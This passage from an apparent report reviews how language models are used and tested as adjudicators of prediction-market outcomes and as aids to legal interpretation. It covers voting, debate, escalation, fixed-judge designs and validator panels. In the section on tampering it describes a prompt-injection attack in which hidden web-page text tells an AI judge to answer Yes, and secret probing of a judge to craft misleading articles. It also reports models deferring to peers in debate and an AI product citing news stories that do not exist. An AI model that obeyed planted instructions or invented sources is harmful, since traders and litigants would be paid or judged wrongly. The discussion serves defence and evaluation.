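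One serious limit of the agreement rates is that the models could have looked up the outcomes. Wen and colleagues told the models to search only for information from before UMA's decision, but they describe nothing that would have stopped a model from opening later pages. An article about a disputed market often reports how it ended, and a model that finds one can copy the result without weighing any evidence. This could have raised the rates by an unknown amount.

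The study also treats UMA's result as the correct answer. In the Strategy, Zelensky and Venezuela markets, the official answer was probably the weaker reading of the rules, so when a model disagrees with UMA, the voters may be the ones in error. Those markets are famous because people objected to them, so they don't show how often UMA gets disputes wrong. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA on 27 markets, and nobody can tell how many of those were DeepSeek's errors without reading them. Wen and colleagues use the Zelensky market as their example of a dispute but do not report how the models answered it.

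The sample also contains fewer hard cases than it seems to. Nechepurenko notes that a first dispute can reset the question, so some of the 259 markets may never have reached a token vote. Wen and colleagues give "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved" as a typical history, which fits a market that settled on its second proposal. If UMA is right that most disputes concern timing, many may have been cases where someone proposed an answer too soon and it was obvious a day later. Agreement of 90 per cent on such a mixture is not very impressive. The rate on the unclear markets alone is unknown and probably lower.

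The rules also change. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by market creators in the blockchain records, so a tester has to choose which version of the rules to show the model. Clarifications can matter as much as the note did in the Strategy market, but Wen and colleagues do not specify whether their models saw them.

### Three models and one set of evidence

Kota dealt with the problem of later pages by doing the searching for the models. The test used 1,189 questions from KalshiBench, a public collection of Kalshi markets with their official outcomes, all of which closed in May 2025 or later. For each question a search engine collected up to ten sources, none published more than one day after the market's resolution date. Three models received the same sources: GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. (The thesis calls the first model GPT-4o in its tables, so there is some doubt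 about which OpenAI model took part.)

Individually, the three models matched Kalshi's answer between 81.24 and 82.42 per cent of the time. Answering No to every question would have scored 59 per cent. A majority vote of the models reached 82.93 per cent, and a vote weighted by each model's stated confidence reached 83.43 per cent. The weighted vote matched Kalshi on 12 more of the 1,189 questions than the best single model did. Kota calls this improvement statistically significant but reports no significance test for this comparison.

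The weighted vote did best on financial markets (93.3 per cent) and sports (92.9 per cent). It scored 79.4 per cent on politics, 66.1 per cent on crypto and 58.0 per cent on companies. The pattern resembles Chainlink's, although crypto fell much further behind here, perhaps because a general web search is a poor way to find a price at an exact minute.

Kota's kind of test compares models' answers with Kalshi's decisions, which have weaknesses of their own. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether a particular model would be "the top-ranked AI model" on a given date. The rule named no ranking, so the outcome depended on which one Kalshi chose, and the researchers left the contract out of their experiment. A model tested on such a contract could match the official answer only by guessing which ranking Kalshi's staff would use.

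### Why three models were barely better than one

Majority voting works well when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose that three judges are each right with probability p, and that one judge's errors have no connection with another's. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives the chance that the majority is right:

3p² − 2p³

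If three models each had the best single model's accuracy of 82.42 per cent and made errors independently, their majority vote would be right about 92 per cent of the time (0.560 for all three being right, plus 0.358 for exactly two). The majority vote was in fact right 82.93 per cent of the time. The three models had nearly the same accuracy, so almost all of the nine-point shortfall must come from their getting the same questions wrong.

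Kota's three models tended to make errors on the same questions, and all three were wrong on 114 of the 1,189. Three independent judges, each with an error rate of 17.58 per cent, would all be wrong on about 0.5 per cent of questions (0.1758³), which is six or seven. Llama was wrong on about 19 per cent of all questions, but on 77 per cent of those DeepSeek got wrong.

Some of this overlap comes from the design, because all three models read the same ten sources and one bad search misled them all. Separate searches might have made the vote more useful, but the models may also share habits of reasoning that more searching would not fix. Chainlink, whose own business depends on combining reports from independent operators, doubts that consensus among models can remove their shared biases, because models increasingly train on the same data.

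### Five types of failure

Kota sorts the errors into five types and gives an example of each, but no count of how often each occurred.

The first is retrieval failure. One market was on whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* during its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, and all three models answered No.

Temporal reasoning errors are mistakes about how the dates of the evidence relate to the period in question. In one case, a contract would pay if the S&P 500 share index rose above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the start of 2026. It did, but the sources contained only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models correctly did not count the forecasts as proof, but they then treated the lack of later reports as proof that the index had never risen above that level.

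In the example of hallucination, the question was whether "Star" appears on a Taylor Swift album. The rules made clear that this meant the word in the lyrics, but one model treated "Star" as a performer or contributor and answered No.

Kota's fourth type is shared bias, in which every model misjudges the evidence in the same way. One contract depended on whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion. All three models identified this but still answered No, because no source confirmed that a bill had become law.

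The fifth type, persuasive error propagation, occurs only when models debate.

These categories overlap. In three of the first four examples, the evidence lacked a decisive fact, and the models treated its absence as a No. They had to answer Yes or No, using their "best judgment" if the evidence was ambiguous, whereas UMA's bot could have answered Too Early. Kota recommends adding an option like that, and it would probably remove some of the confident errors.

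The Medicaid example also resembles the argument over Strategy's bitcoin sale, where the No side treated a lack of confirmation by the deadline as if the event had not happened. In this way, caution about evidence can add a requirement that the contract never contained. Only the Taylor Swift question depended on the meaning of words, and its answer was in the rules. The thesis is mainly a study of fact-finding, and it offers little evidence about how models handle wording that really has two meanings.

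### How debate spread errors

In Kota's second design, the models answered separately, read each other's reasoning without names attached, and could then revise their answers. In an earlier experiment that Kota cites, this kind of debate raised accuracy on arithmetic from about 70 to 95 per cent. On the Kalshi questions, however, accuracy after debate was 76.11 per cent, lower than that of any of the models working alone.

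Kota's explanation is that models can check each other's arithmetic but often can't check each other's interpretation of evidence. If one model makes an arithmetic error, another can point to the line where it happened. When the sources are thin or conflicting, a confident argument for the wrong answer looks much like one for the right answer. Language models also tend to defer to others' opinions. The OpenAI model, whose errors overlapped least with those of the other two, changed 26 right answers to wrong ones after reading their arguments and corrected only 16 wrong ones. A model that often disagrees with two similar models adds an independent judgment to a vote, but in a debate the other two may sway it simply because they outnumber it.

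Errors did spread this way, but too rarely to explain the fall in accuracy. The models revised only 88 of their 3,567 individual answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. The final result was right on 81 fewer questions than the simple majority vote in the first design.

Nearly all of that loss was on questions where the models gave the same answer at the start. In the voting design, the three were unanimous on 978 questions and wrong on 114 of them. In the debate design, they were unanimous in the first round on 1,002 questions and wrong on 198. Because the models revised so few answers, they must have made most of those errors before seeing each other's arguments.

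The cause may be a small difference between otherwise similar instructions. In the first round of the debate, the models had to decide "based only on the evidence provided". The voting instructions also told them to use the evidence provided, but omitted the word "only". A model that follows the stricter wording may answer No even more often when the sources are incomplete. Kota did not test this by running the debate with the voting instructions. The experiment shows that debate brought no benefit, but it is doubtful that debate itself caused the seven-point drop.

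Debate scored 68 per cent on questions about companies and voting scored 58 per cent, but there were only 50 such questions, so the difference is five answers.

### Passing doubtful cases to people

Voting added little accuracy, but a split vote was a good warning of error. When Kota's three models agreed, their answer was right 88.34 per cent of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.82 per cent of the time. Confidence helped to identify the more reliable unanimous answers. On the 563 questions where the models agreed and their average confidence was above the median of 0.91, they were right 97.87 per cent of the time. For split votes, high confidence made no useful difference.

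Kota therefore proposes settling the confident, unanimous cases automatically and passing the rest to people, a step known as escalation. This would settle about 47 per cent of the questions without human review. The accuracy on the remaining 53 per cent follows from the overall score of 83.43 per cent:

(83.43 − 0.47 × 97.87) ÷ 0.53 ≈ 71 per cent

The unrounded counts give a slightly lower figure of 441 right answers out of 626, or 70 per cent. So the overall score averages a half that the system handles well with a half in which it would pay the wrong side about three times in ten.

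The 97.87 per cent may be somewhat optimistic, because Kota chose the dividing line and measured its performance on the same questions. A platform would have to check it on new ones. The system would also have paid out on 12 wrong answers without human review. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much money was in those 12 markets, since the score gives a market worth a few thousand dollars the same weight as one worth $60 million. Kalshi or Polymarket could reasonably send every large market to a person, whatever the models' confidence.

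Disagreement between models reveals some errors better than others. It helps when the evidence leads the models to different answers, but not when they all misread a rule in the same way, as three models with the same tendencies might do with an undefined word. A contract with two reasonable meanings could therefore pass as an easy case if every model chose the same meaning.

Escalation only helps if the people who take over the question do better than the models. Kalshi's staff probably would on most factual questions, given time to look things up. UMA's token holders should also beat 70 per cent on plain facts, but the Strategy vote gives less reason to trust them on what the rules mean.

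### A test with newer models

The strongest models in these tests date from 2025, and several are older. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment by the forecasting company FutureSearch, in which AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and resolved the questions. If they disagreed, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker.

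A human expert then checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9 per cent, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 9.8 per cent. This answer key is better than those in the other studies because an independent person checked the evidence instead of relying on a platform's decision. The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, which gives some idea of the labor that automation would save.

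This error rate is much lower than in Kota's test, but the newer models explain only part of the difference. The agents could run their own searches, while Kota's models were limited to ten sources. The questions were also unusually clear. Bosse and colleagues started with 14,073 and kept only those that other AI agents had rated "great" for lack of ambiguity and "very certainly" resolvable. Most of the vague and contradictory rules that cause problems on Polymarket would have failed that filter.

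Even so, in two of the four errors, the system failed to recognize that a question had no proper answer. The expert cancelled three of the 100 questions because the named source had not published the data, in one case because of the US government shutdown. The system identified only one of these. Across all 1,499 questions, the Gemini agents on their own would have cancelled none. Bosse and colleagues found that the agents tended to accept search excerpts at face value without checking whether the rules allowed that source. This weakness matters for unclear contracts because an adjudicator has to notice when the rules don't determine an answer.

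The experiment also supports the suspicion about Kota's debate instructions. Two of the Gemini agents had identical instructions and gave different answers on 70 questions. Each differed from the third agent, which had different instructions, on 100 to 102 questions. Before relying on a model, a platform would need to test it with the exact instructions the platform plans to use.

AI products that traders use still fabricate information, even though models have improved. CJR's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (August 2026) reported that AI-written news timelines on Polymarket's site contained many errors, including references to news stories that do not exist. The timelines do not settle markets, and the model that writes them may not be a strong one. But the errors are still a reason to check that a cited article exists and supports the claim, which a filter that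 only looks for a link cannot do.

The published results can't provide an error rate for the leading models of December 2026, which are considerably stronger than any model tested. Mistakes in counting posts or putting dates in order should now be much rarer. Other problems in these studies don't depend on the model's ability, since no model can cite a report that nobody has published or identify which unnamed ranking Kalshi's staff will consult.

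Agreement with past decisions will also become a less useful measure as models improve. Suppose UMA's voters were wrong in 5 per cent of disputed markets. A perfect adjudicator would agree with them 95 per cent of the time, while a model that had learned to predict the voters, including their mistakes, could agree with them 100 per cent of the time. To tell which is the better judge, a tester needs correct answers that do not come from the voters.

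## Fixing the AI judge and checking the rules before trading starts

In the Strategy market, Polymarket supplied the decisive sentence after people had placed their bets. In a January 2026 article for a16z crypto, the crypto arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposed a way to prevent this. Whoever creates a market would also choose the AI system that settles it, and nobody could change the system or its instructions afterwards.

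The market's creator would write the resolution rules as usual, then name the exact model (down to its dated version), the exact prompt it will receive and the sources it may consult. A cryptographic record of these choices goes on the blockchain, such as a hash, which is a short string computed from a text that changes if any character of the text changes. Traders can read everything before they bet and stay out if they dislike the arrangement. When the market closes, the named model runs with the named prompt, and its answer determines who gets paid.

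Hall's main argument is that a model owns no tokens and takes no bribes. He compares UMA's voters with the committees that rule on credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. Major market participants sit on those committees, and critics have complained of conflicts of interest there too.

The proposal would stop helpful clarifications as well as harmful ones. For example, if the prompt sets no cut-off for evidence, the model has to choose one itself when it decides the outcome. Hall would let people decide which models to trust and what to do when one is obviously wrong. But the losing side will always claim that the model was obviously wrong, and if a committee can overrule the model, people are again the final adjudicators. The published terms would need to set out the committee's powers from the start.

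Gensyn launched the closest working version, a platform called Delphi, in April 2026. The company's backers include a16z crypto, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*. Each market runs as its own smart contract, which Gensyn can hide from its app but cannot rewrite. The market's creator writes the prompt from a template with slots for definitions, sources and edge cases. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* says the company added the templates because trials had shown that a vague prompt was the easiest way to get a wrong settlement. Creators therefore still have to draft clear rules, but they now do it in the prompt.

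### Does the judge have to be right?

Hall concedes that models make mistakes, but thinks traders can allow for a model's known habits: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." Taken literally, this can't be enough. A judge that always answered No would be perfectly predictable. Nobody would pay anything for Yes, so nobody would lose money unfairly, but the market would be useless.

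A milder case is more instructive. Suppose an event has a 40 per cent chance of happening. The model misses a fifth of the events that do happen, and wrongly answers Yes for 5 per cent of those that don't. A Yes share is then worth the chance that the model *answers* Yes:

0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.35

A trader who knows the error rates can pay 35 cents for a fair bet. But anyone who reads the price as a forecast will underestimate the event's probability by five points, and can correct for this only if they know the error rates too. For unclear contracts, nobody is likely to know them, because each case is unusual in its own way. Hall himself complains that when humans resolve contracts badly, prices become a "murky mix" of the event's probability and guesses about the ruling. A model with well-known quirks would have the same effect on prices.

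Hall expects "sophisticated traders" to allow for the AI judge's quirks, but other traders may not. Many people in the Khamenei market seem not to have read a written exception, and they would be unlikely to study a language model's habits. Someone who buys Yes shares as insurance against a real loss also needs the payment when the loss occurs, and a fair discount on the share price doesn't replace it.

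Predictable rulings are therefore enough to make a market fair among well-informed traders, but not to make it a useful forecast or a dependable hedge. Even that fairness would have been an improvement on the Strategy market. Locking in the model before trading starts doesn't make its ruling fully predictable, though, because traders can't know what evidence it will find on the closing day.

### Runs that differ and models that disappear

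The same model with the same prompt can give different answers, as GPT-4o often did on disputed markets. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, a reply to Hall, attributes this to graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations at once. The order in which these finish varies slightly, and the tiny differences can compound into a different output.

Engineers can largely stop an AI judge from giving different outputs for the same input. Bankless reports that the developers of a system called EigenAI got identical outputs in all 10,000 test runs, with little loss of speed. They required everyone to use the same model of chip and replaced the chip's standard math software with versions that do the calculations in a strict order. Gensyn says its software gives identical outputs even on different kinds of hardware.

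Repeatable answers can still be arbitrary. If a model would answer Yes in 55 of 100 ordinary runs, forcing it to repeat one particular run lets everyone check the answer, but that answer is still close to a coin toss. Taking the majority of 25 runs would be only a little better, since Yes would then win about 69 per cent of the time. Publishing the split would be more useful, because such a close split is a good reason to send the case to a person.

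Companies retire old versions of the models they host. This matters little for a market that closes next month, but a market on the 2028 US presidential election could still be open when its judge is retired. Gensyn's documentation lists GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 as examples of hosted judges, and all three already have newer versions. The market's creator could name a successor, but a newer model may interpret the same rules differently. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, avoids this because a saved copy keeps working, but it will be out of date by the time it rules.

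### Tampering with what the judge reads

Hall's own example of tampering is a contract on territorial control in Ukraine that named one online map as its source. Someone allegedly edited the map to change the outcome. A fixed AI judge would not have prevented this, because a model told to follow the map would have ruled from the edited version.

Hall recommends relying on several independent sources, which makes tampering harder. But sources can disagree even when no one has tampered with them, as they did in Venezuela, so the prompt has to rank them or specify how many must agree. It would also help to require that the map show a change for several days before it counts, so that its publisher has time to notice a false edit.

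Hall discusses planted news stories and poisoned training data, but not instructions hidden in web pages. A page can contain text that people don't see, such as white letters on a white background, instructing any AI system that reads it to answer Yes. Language models receive their instructions and their evidence as one stream of text, and sometimes follow instructions that appear in the evidence. If the judge can search the whole web, this attack could be much cheaper than corrupting a major newspaper.

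One defense is to filter out suspicious text before the judge reads it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a study of AI systems that draft consensus statements for groups, points out that attackers can study a public detector and design around it, however good it is. Hall's proposal makes this worse because its appeal is that everything is public. Restricting the judge to a short list of sites where strangers can't post seems safer than any filter. The judge could also be required to quote the passage it relied on, so that a person can check it before anyone is paid.

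Traders can also test the judge itself, and some of this testing is healthy. Before betting on Zelensky's clothes, a trader could describe a black jacket worn without a tie and see whether the model counts it as a suit. But someone planning to plant an article could also test thousands of versions in secret until one changed the model's answer.

Keeping the model secret until the market closes would prevent attackers from tailoring text to it, and a hash published at the start would still let traders verify later that nobody had swapped it. But traders would then be betting on an unknown judge, which loses much of the benefit of fixing the judge before trading. Drawing the judge at random from a published list of perhaps ten models looks like a better compromise. Honest traders could test all ten, while an attacker would need a text that worked on most of them.

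### What a proof about the run can establish

Outsiders can check in several ways that the promised model produced the answer. The simplest is to run the model again. On Delphi, a creator who picks an open-weight judge gets a receipt containing the model's name, the full prompt with the evidence, and a hash of the computation. Anyone can repeat the run and compare hashes, according to Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*. Creators can instead pick a hosted model, which does its own web searches, but then nobody can repeat the run exactly and traders have to trust the company hosting it.

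Secure hardware could let the owner of a private model prove which model ran without publishing the weights. A protected part of the chip signs a statement that a particular program ran inside it. Traders have to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody has broken the protection. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust by showing mathematically that a computation was correct, without anyone having to repeat it. Producing one for a large language model takes far more computing than running the model.

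A method that needs less computation is to accept the result unless someone challenges it, and to produce a proof only then. *Fortytwo* (2025), a paper on networks of AI models, argues that the challenge period, typically seven days, is too long for most uses. In a prediction market, a seven-day wait would probably be acceptable when the sum is large, since a dispute before UMA already takes several days.

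All these methods verify the computation but not the evidence. Gensyn acknowledges this with the example of a market on whether the oil price will exceed $120 by 14 April. When an open-weight model is the judge, the creator looks up the price by hand and adds it to the prompt. If the creator enters $127 instead of $107, by mistake or on purpose, the model answers Yes instead of No, and the receipt is valid in both cases.

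The creator of a Delphi market also puts up its initial money and keeps a position in it, so the person who supplies the evidence may gain from one of the answers. A slanted selection of press reports about a lawsuit is harder to expose than a false oil price, which anyone can check. A creator could try several selections and publish only the run that gave the answer they wanted, and the receipt would not reveal the discarded runs. To prevent this, the market's terms would have to fix in advance how and when to collect the evidence, and which run counts.

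A proof also can't show that the model read the rules correctly. In the Strategy market, it could have shown that a particular model answered No to a prompt that included Polymarket's note, but nobody had complained about the computation.

### Several models voting in a smart contract

GenLayer, a blockchain project, uses a panel of models instead of one fixed judge. Its smart contracts can read web pages and query language models. Computers called validators, whose operators run different models, decide the answer.

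The network picks validators at random for each case. One of them, the leader, runs the contract and proposes a result. The others run it independently and submit encrypted votes, which they reveal only after everyone has committed. This improves on UMA's Discord debates because no validator can copy another's vote. If a majority agrees, the network accepts the result and opens a window for appeals. If not, a new leader may try, or the case may end as "Undetermined", according to GenLayer.

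Two honest validators may word their answers differently or, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes, reach different results even with the same model. This conflicts with the assumption blockchains normally make, that honest computers given the same input produce the same output, and the paper calls the conflict an open problem. GenLayer lets the contract's developer require identical outputs, have a language model decide whether the outputs are close enough under stated criteria, or write a custom test. Requiring identical outputs suits a bare Yes or No. Longer answers need one of the other two methods, and a language model that compares answers can make its own mistakes.

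Anyone can appeal a result by posting a bond. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators then join the original group and decide whether the case should be reevaluated. If they decide it should, a new leader evaluates it and the combined group votes. The number of validators doubles with each further appeal until there is a majority or every validator has taken part. Appellants get a reward if they succeed and may lose the bond if they don't.

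GenLayer justifies the growing panels with Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a bigger jury is more likely to be right if each juror is right more often than not and the jurors err independently. The models Kota tested did not err independently. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 identical errors.

The theorem also works in reverse. If 60 per cent of GenLayer's validators run models that misread a rule, a random panel of five will get the case wrong about 68 per cent of the time, and a panel of 25 about 85 per cent. Appeals to larger panels are good at correcting an unlucky draw of validators, but when most validators' models share a misreading, each appeal makes the wrong answer more likely.

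Random selection and mixed models make GenLayer harder to attack than a single known judge. GenLayer argues that hidden instructions are much less likely to fool several different models at once, and validators can also filter the input. That is plausible for instructions tuned to one model, but using several models doesn't help against a convincing false article, which would mislead them all. Random selection also means traders don't know which models will decide their case, so they lose much of the predictability that Hall wanted.

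GenLayer was still a test network in the first half of 2026. Its roadmap has three test stages: Asimov for the infrastructure, Bradbury for the AI models, and Clarke as a rehearsal for the public launch, with final security audits after that. Bradbury started in March, according to Stakely's *GenLayer launches Bradbury, its new testnet for testing AI within blockchain consensus* (2026). It was meant to settle, among other things, how to reward and penalize honest, lazy and malicious validators. If validators lose money for voting with the minority, their operators will have the same reason as UMA's voters to predict the majority instead of judging the case.

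### Predicting disputes from the wording

All these designs start from the rules as written. It would be better to catch bad rules before anyone trades on them. Two studies have tested whether AI can do this, and their results seem to contradict each other.

The more encouraging study is the Free Systems one by Hall's group, which linked three flaws in the rules to later disputes. The researchers drew up a list of ten flaws, including those three, with help from Claude. GPT-4.1 then scored each of the 10,000 contracts on every flaw, from 0 (no concern) to 3 (severe ambiguity). An early version of the prompt was too lenient about "a consensus of credible reporting", so the researchers told GPT-4.1 to score each contract on the weakest way of resolving it that the rules allowed. They then trained a separate statistical model on the ten scores and the record of disputes. Given one disputed and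 one undisputed contract, it picked out the disputed one about three times in four.

The group turned these predictions into grades like those for bonds. Contracts with the worst grade, CCC, were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those graded A. But disputes are rare, so most CCC contracts still settle without one. If one in 200 A contracts led to a dispute, about one in 59 CCC contracts would. A bad grade therefore justifies spending ten minutes rewriting the rules, but not refusing to list the market.

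Instead of such training, Wen and colleagues gave their models twelve examples, nine of them disputed, and asked for a direct prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 57 per cent. It flagged about a third of the contracts that later led to disputes and about a fifth of those that did not.

The 75 per cent figure is for picking the disputed contract out of a pair, which is easier than labelling contracts one at a time, the task behind the 57 per cent figure. If the risk scores of disputed and undisputed contracts follow bell curves of equal width, 75 per cent accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 68 per cent on single contracts. On that assumption, the fairer comparison is about 68 per cent against 57.

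Training on thousands of real outcomes is a likelier reason for the rest of the difference, since the weight given to each fault then comes from the data. The strength of the language models is probably not the reason, because GPT-4.1 is older than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The studies also counted different disputes. Hall's group left out those that UMA had dismissed because someone proposed an answer too early, whereas Wen and colleagues counted every dispute that a user had started. Early proposals have little to do with how clearly the rules are written, so including those cases makes it harder to predict disputes from the wording.

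Wen and colleagues attribute disputes mainly to outside events, but their experiment shows only that the four models they tested could not predict disputes when asked directly. One of their results suggests that the contracts' wording did contain a signal. GPT-4o was right on only 40 per cent of 1,098 contracts, which is far too low to be chance. Reversing its answers would have given 60 per cent, better than any of the four models. Perhaps platforms write longer and more careful rules for controversial events, and GPT-4o treated careful rules as a sign that a dispute was unlikely. The result could also be an accident of how the researchers chose the undisputed contracts.

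The Free Systems result has weaknesses too. The group worries that GPT-4.1's training data covered some of the disputes whose rules it graded. The data can't have included the Zelensky dispute, since OpenAI released the model two months before it, but the people who wrote the list of faults knew about that case. The researchers plan to grade contracts that have not yet resolved, which would show whether the result depends on hindsight.

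Even a clear result would not show whether better wording prevents disputes. A platform could test this by taking several thousand contracts with poor grades, rewriting a random half before listing, and comparing how often each half is disputed. Kalshi and Polymarket list enough markets to do this within months.

A platform that had fixed its judge in advance could also test it on imaginary outcomes before trading opened, such as Strategy selling on a Saturday and reporting the sale on Monday. If the judge gave inconsistent answers, or one the drafter did not intend, the drafter could add a sentence to the rules before anyone had money on the result. This only works for complications that somebody thinks of, but a late filing was not hard to imagine.

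## Judges and researchers asking language models what words mean

Some US judges have asked publicly available chatbots about disputed words. The best-known case is *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. James Snell, a landscaper, had dug a pit, built a retaining wall and installed a ground-level trampoline with a decorative wooden cap. Someone was injured on the trampoline, and Snell's insurer refused to pay the resulting claim. The policy covered "landscaping", and the two sides disagreed about whether this job fitted the word's ordinary meaning.

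Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. ChatGPT replied that it could. In a separate opinion, reproduced in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024), Newsom suggested that courts at least consider whether language models might help with such questions. ChatGPT's reply did not affect the result. Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) explains that Snell, the policyholder, lost because he had denied doing "any recreational or playground equipment construction" in his insurance application.

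Newsom's main reason was the training data. Models learn from text ranging from novels to comment threads, so he thought they could predict "how, in the main, ordinary people ordinarily use words and phrases". *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) lists the dangers he also saw. A lawyer or judge could try different prompts until one gave the answer they wanted, much as lawyers already choose between dictionaries. Future litigants might plant text in the training data, and courts might come to rely on the models too much.

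*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a more basic problem: asking a chatbot for a term's ordinary meaning assumes there is only one. An in-ground trampoline is a borderline case of landscaping, and ordinary readers might well disagree about whether it counts. A survey would show that disagreement, but a single chatbot answer usually won't.

Newsom queried chatbots again later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and the court had to decide whether pointing a gun counts. The Eleventh Circuit followed its own precedent, so the chatbots' answers again had no effect on the outcome. This time Newsom repeated his question and got answers that differed in wording but had a "common core", according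 to Greenberg Traurig's *Sequel Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024). He found the variation reassuring, because a survey of English speakers would vary in the same way. But asking one model repeatedly is more like asking one person repeatedly than surveying many people.

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), judges on the D.C. Court of Appeals used ChatGPT on a question of fact. Niya Ross had left her dog in a parked car for over an hour on a 98-degree day, with the windows slightly open. The majority overturned her conviction for cruelty because the prosecution had relied on common knowledge instead of proving how hot the car was or that the dog was in distress. Judge Joshua Deahl, dissenting, asked ChatGPT whether it could say beyond a reasonable doubt that leaving a dog in such heat was likely to harm it, and ChatGPT said yes. The question, as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's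 *DC Court of Appeals Weighs In on Use of Large Language Models*, did not mention the open windows. A similar query about an earlier case, on whether a car was worth more than $1,000, got a more cautious answer. So ChatGPT did not agree with everything, but its answer about the dog was limited by the judge's summary of the facts.

Lawyers have not settled whether the practice is legitimate. In August 2026, Colorado Lawyer examined whether courts can use models to interpret insurance policies, starting from Newsom's first opinion.

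### Generative interpretation

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed a more systematic method in *Generative Interpretation* (2024). They give a model the contract's wording, ask which of the rival readings fits it better, and repeat the question in about twenty paraphrases to check whether the answer changes.

They also use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words or phrases, with similar lists for phrases that appear in similar contexts. Two lists are often compared by treating them as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. One can study what "flood" covers in an insurance policy by comparing its embedding with those of possible causes of damage. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) summarizes a comparison in which "heavy rainfall" came out closer to "flood"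 than "burst pipe" did. This fits most people's intuition, but the measure is rough. Opposites such as "flood" and "drought" can also have similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts, and no particular distance separates what a definition includes from what it excludes.

"Generative Interpretation" tests language models on a royalty agreement from *Ellington v. EMI Music* (2014), which referred to a publisher's "other affiliates". The parties disagreed about whether this meant only companies that were affiliates at the time of signing, or also later ones. The models included the later ones, whereas New York's highest court had excluded them.

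Arbel and Hoffman claim that models can help courts find what the parties probably meant and estimate how ambiguous a term is. They think the models only need to be harder to misuse than the alternatives. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) object that models do not always give the same answer, and that even a consistent answer may not measure what people understand by the words. The Ellington example illustrates the second objection, because the models and the court disagreed and the experiment could not establish which was right.

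### Changing the form of the question

Jonathan Choi tested reliability in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. He had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's article, a hundred times as many as they had used. For each paraphrase, he compared the probabilities a model gave the two possible answers. The results depended heavily on the phrasing, the model, and how he converted its raw output into an answer. Some paraphrases changed the wording considerably, though, so a model may have had reason to answer them differently.

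Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, made small edits to Newsom's two questions until the chatbots supported the opposite conclusion. They were trying to produce failures, so their results show what a motivated lawyer could do but don't measure how often a careful judge would get a misleading answer. They also dispute Newsom's argument about training data, because a model trained on millions of conversations doesn't necessarily reflect how people use "landscaping" in them. Its answer may instead repeat what people have written *about* the word in dictionaries and online arguments. If so, a judge who asks a chatbot may get much the same information as a dictionary would give, without knowing its source.

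The largest experiment, *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 models on 138 short insurance disputes. About 1,340 people had already judged whether the policy covered the loss in these disputes. The researchers asked each model about each dispute in nine ways. Some versions only changed the order of the choices, from "yes or no" to "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policyholder was covered, or was not covered.

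Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes in the plain yes-or-no form. Only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model and a dispute produced the same answer in all nine forms of the question. One large Llama model's rate of finding the policyholder covered differed by 46 percentage points depending on whether the question asked it to agree that he was covered or that he was not.

These figures understate how well the better models did. GPT-4, the strongest in the test, answered consistently across all nine forms of the question for only five disputes, but across at least eight of the nine for 68. One form asked whether the model disagreed that someone was *not* covered, which confuses people too. The researchers also took each answer from the first word, so the models had no chance to reason. But even without the four most troublesome forms, the answers agreed only a third of the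 time.

GPT-4's agreement with people was moderate at best. With the plain question, its probabilities explained 60 per cent of the variation in how many people thought each loss was covered. With the best possible cut-off, they predicted the majority's view 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered". In one dispute, a sculptor fills an upstairs bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 gave a probability of nearly 1 that she was covered, but only 17 per cent of people thought she was. The question had asked specifically about the words "internal source", which describe a bath, but people probably also considered that paint isn't water.

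An error rate of one in six is bad for a tool meant to report what ordinary people think, but judges make such errors too. Eric Martínez tested GPT-4 on disputes from real court cases and found that it agreed with most laypeople on 78 per cent of the questions. He concluded that this was at least as good as the courts' record. Purushothama and colleagues accept that his numbers are compatible with theirs, but reply that a judge should hesitate to trust a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate which answers are wrong.

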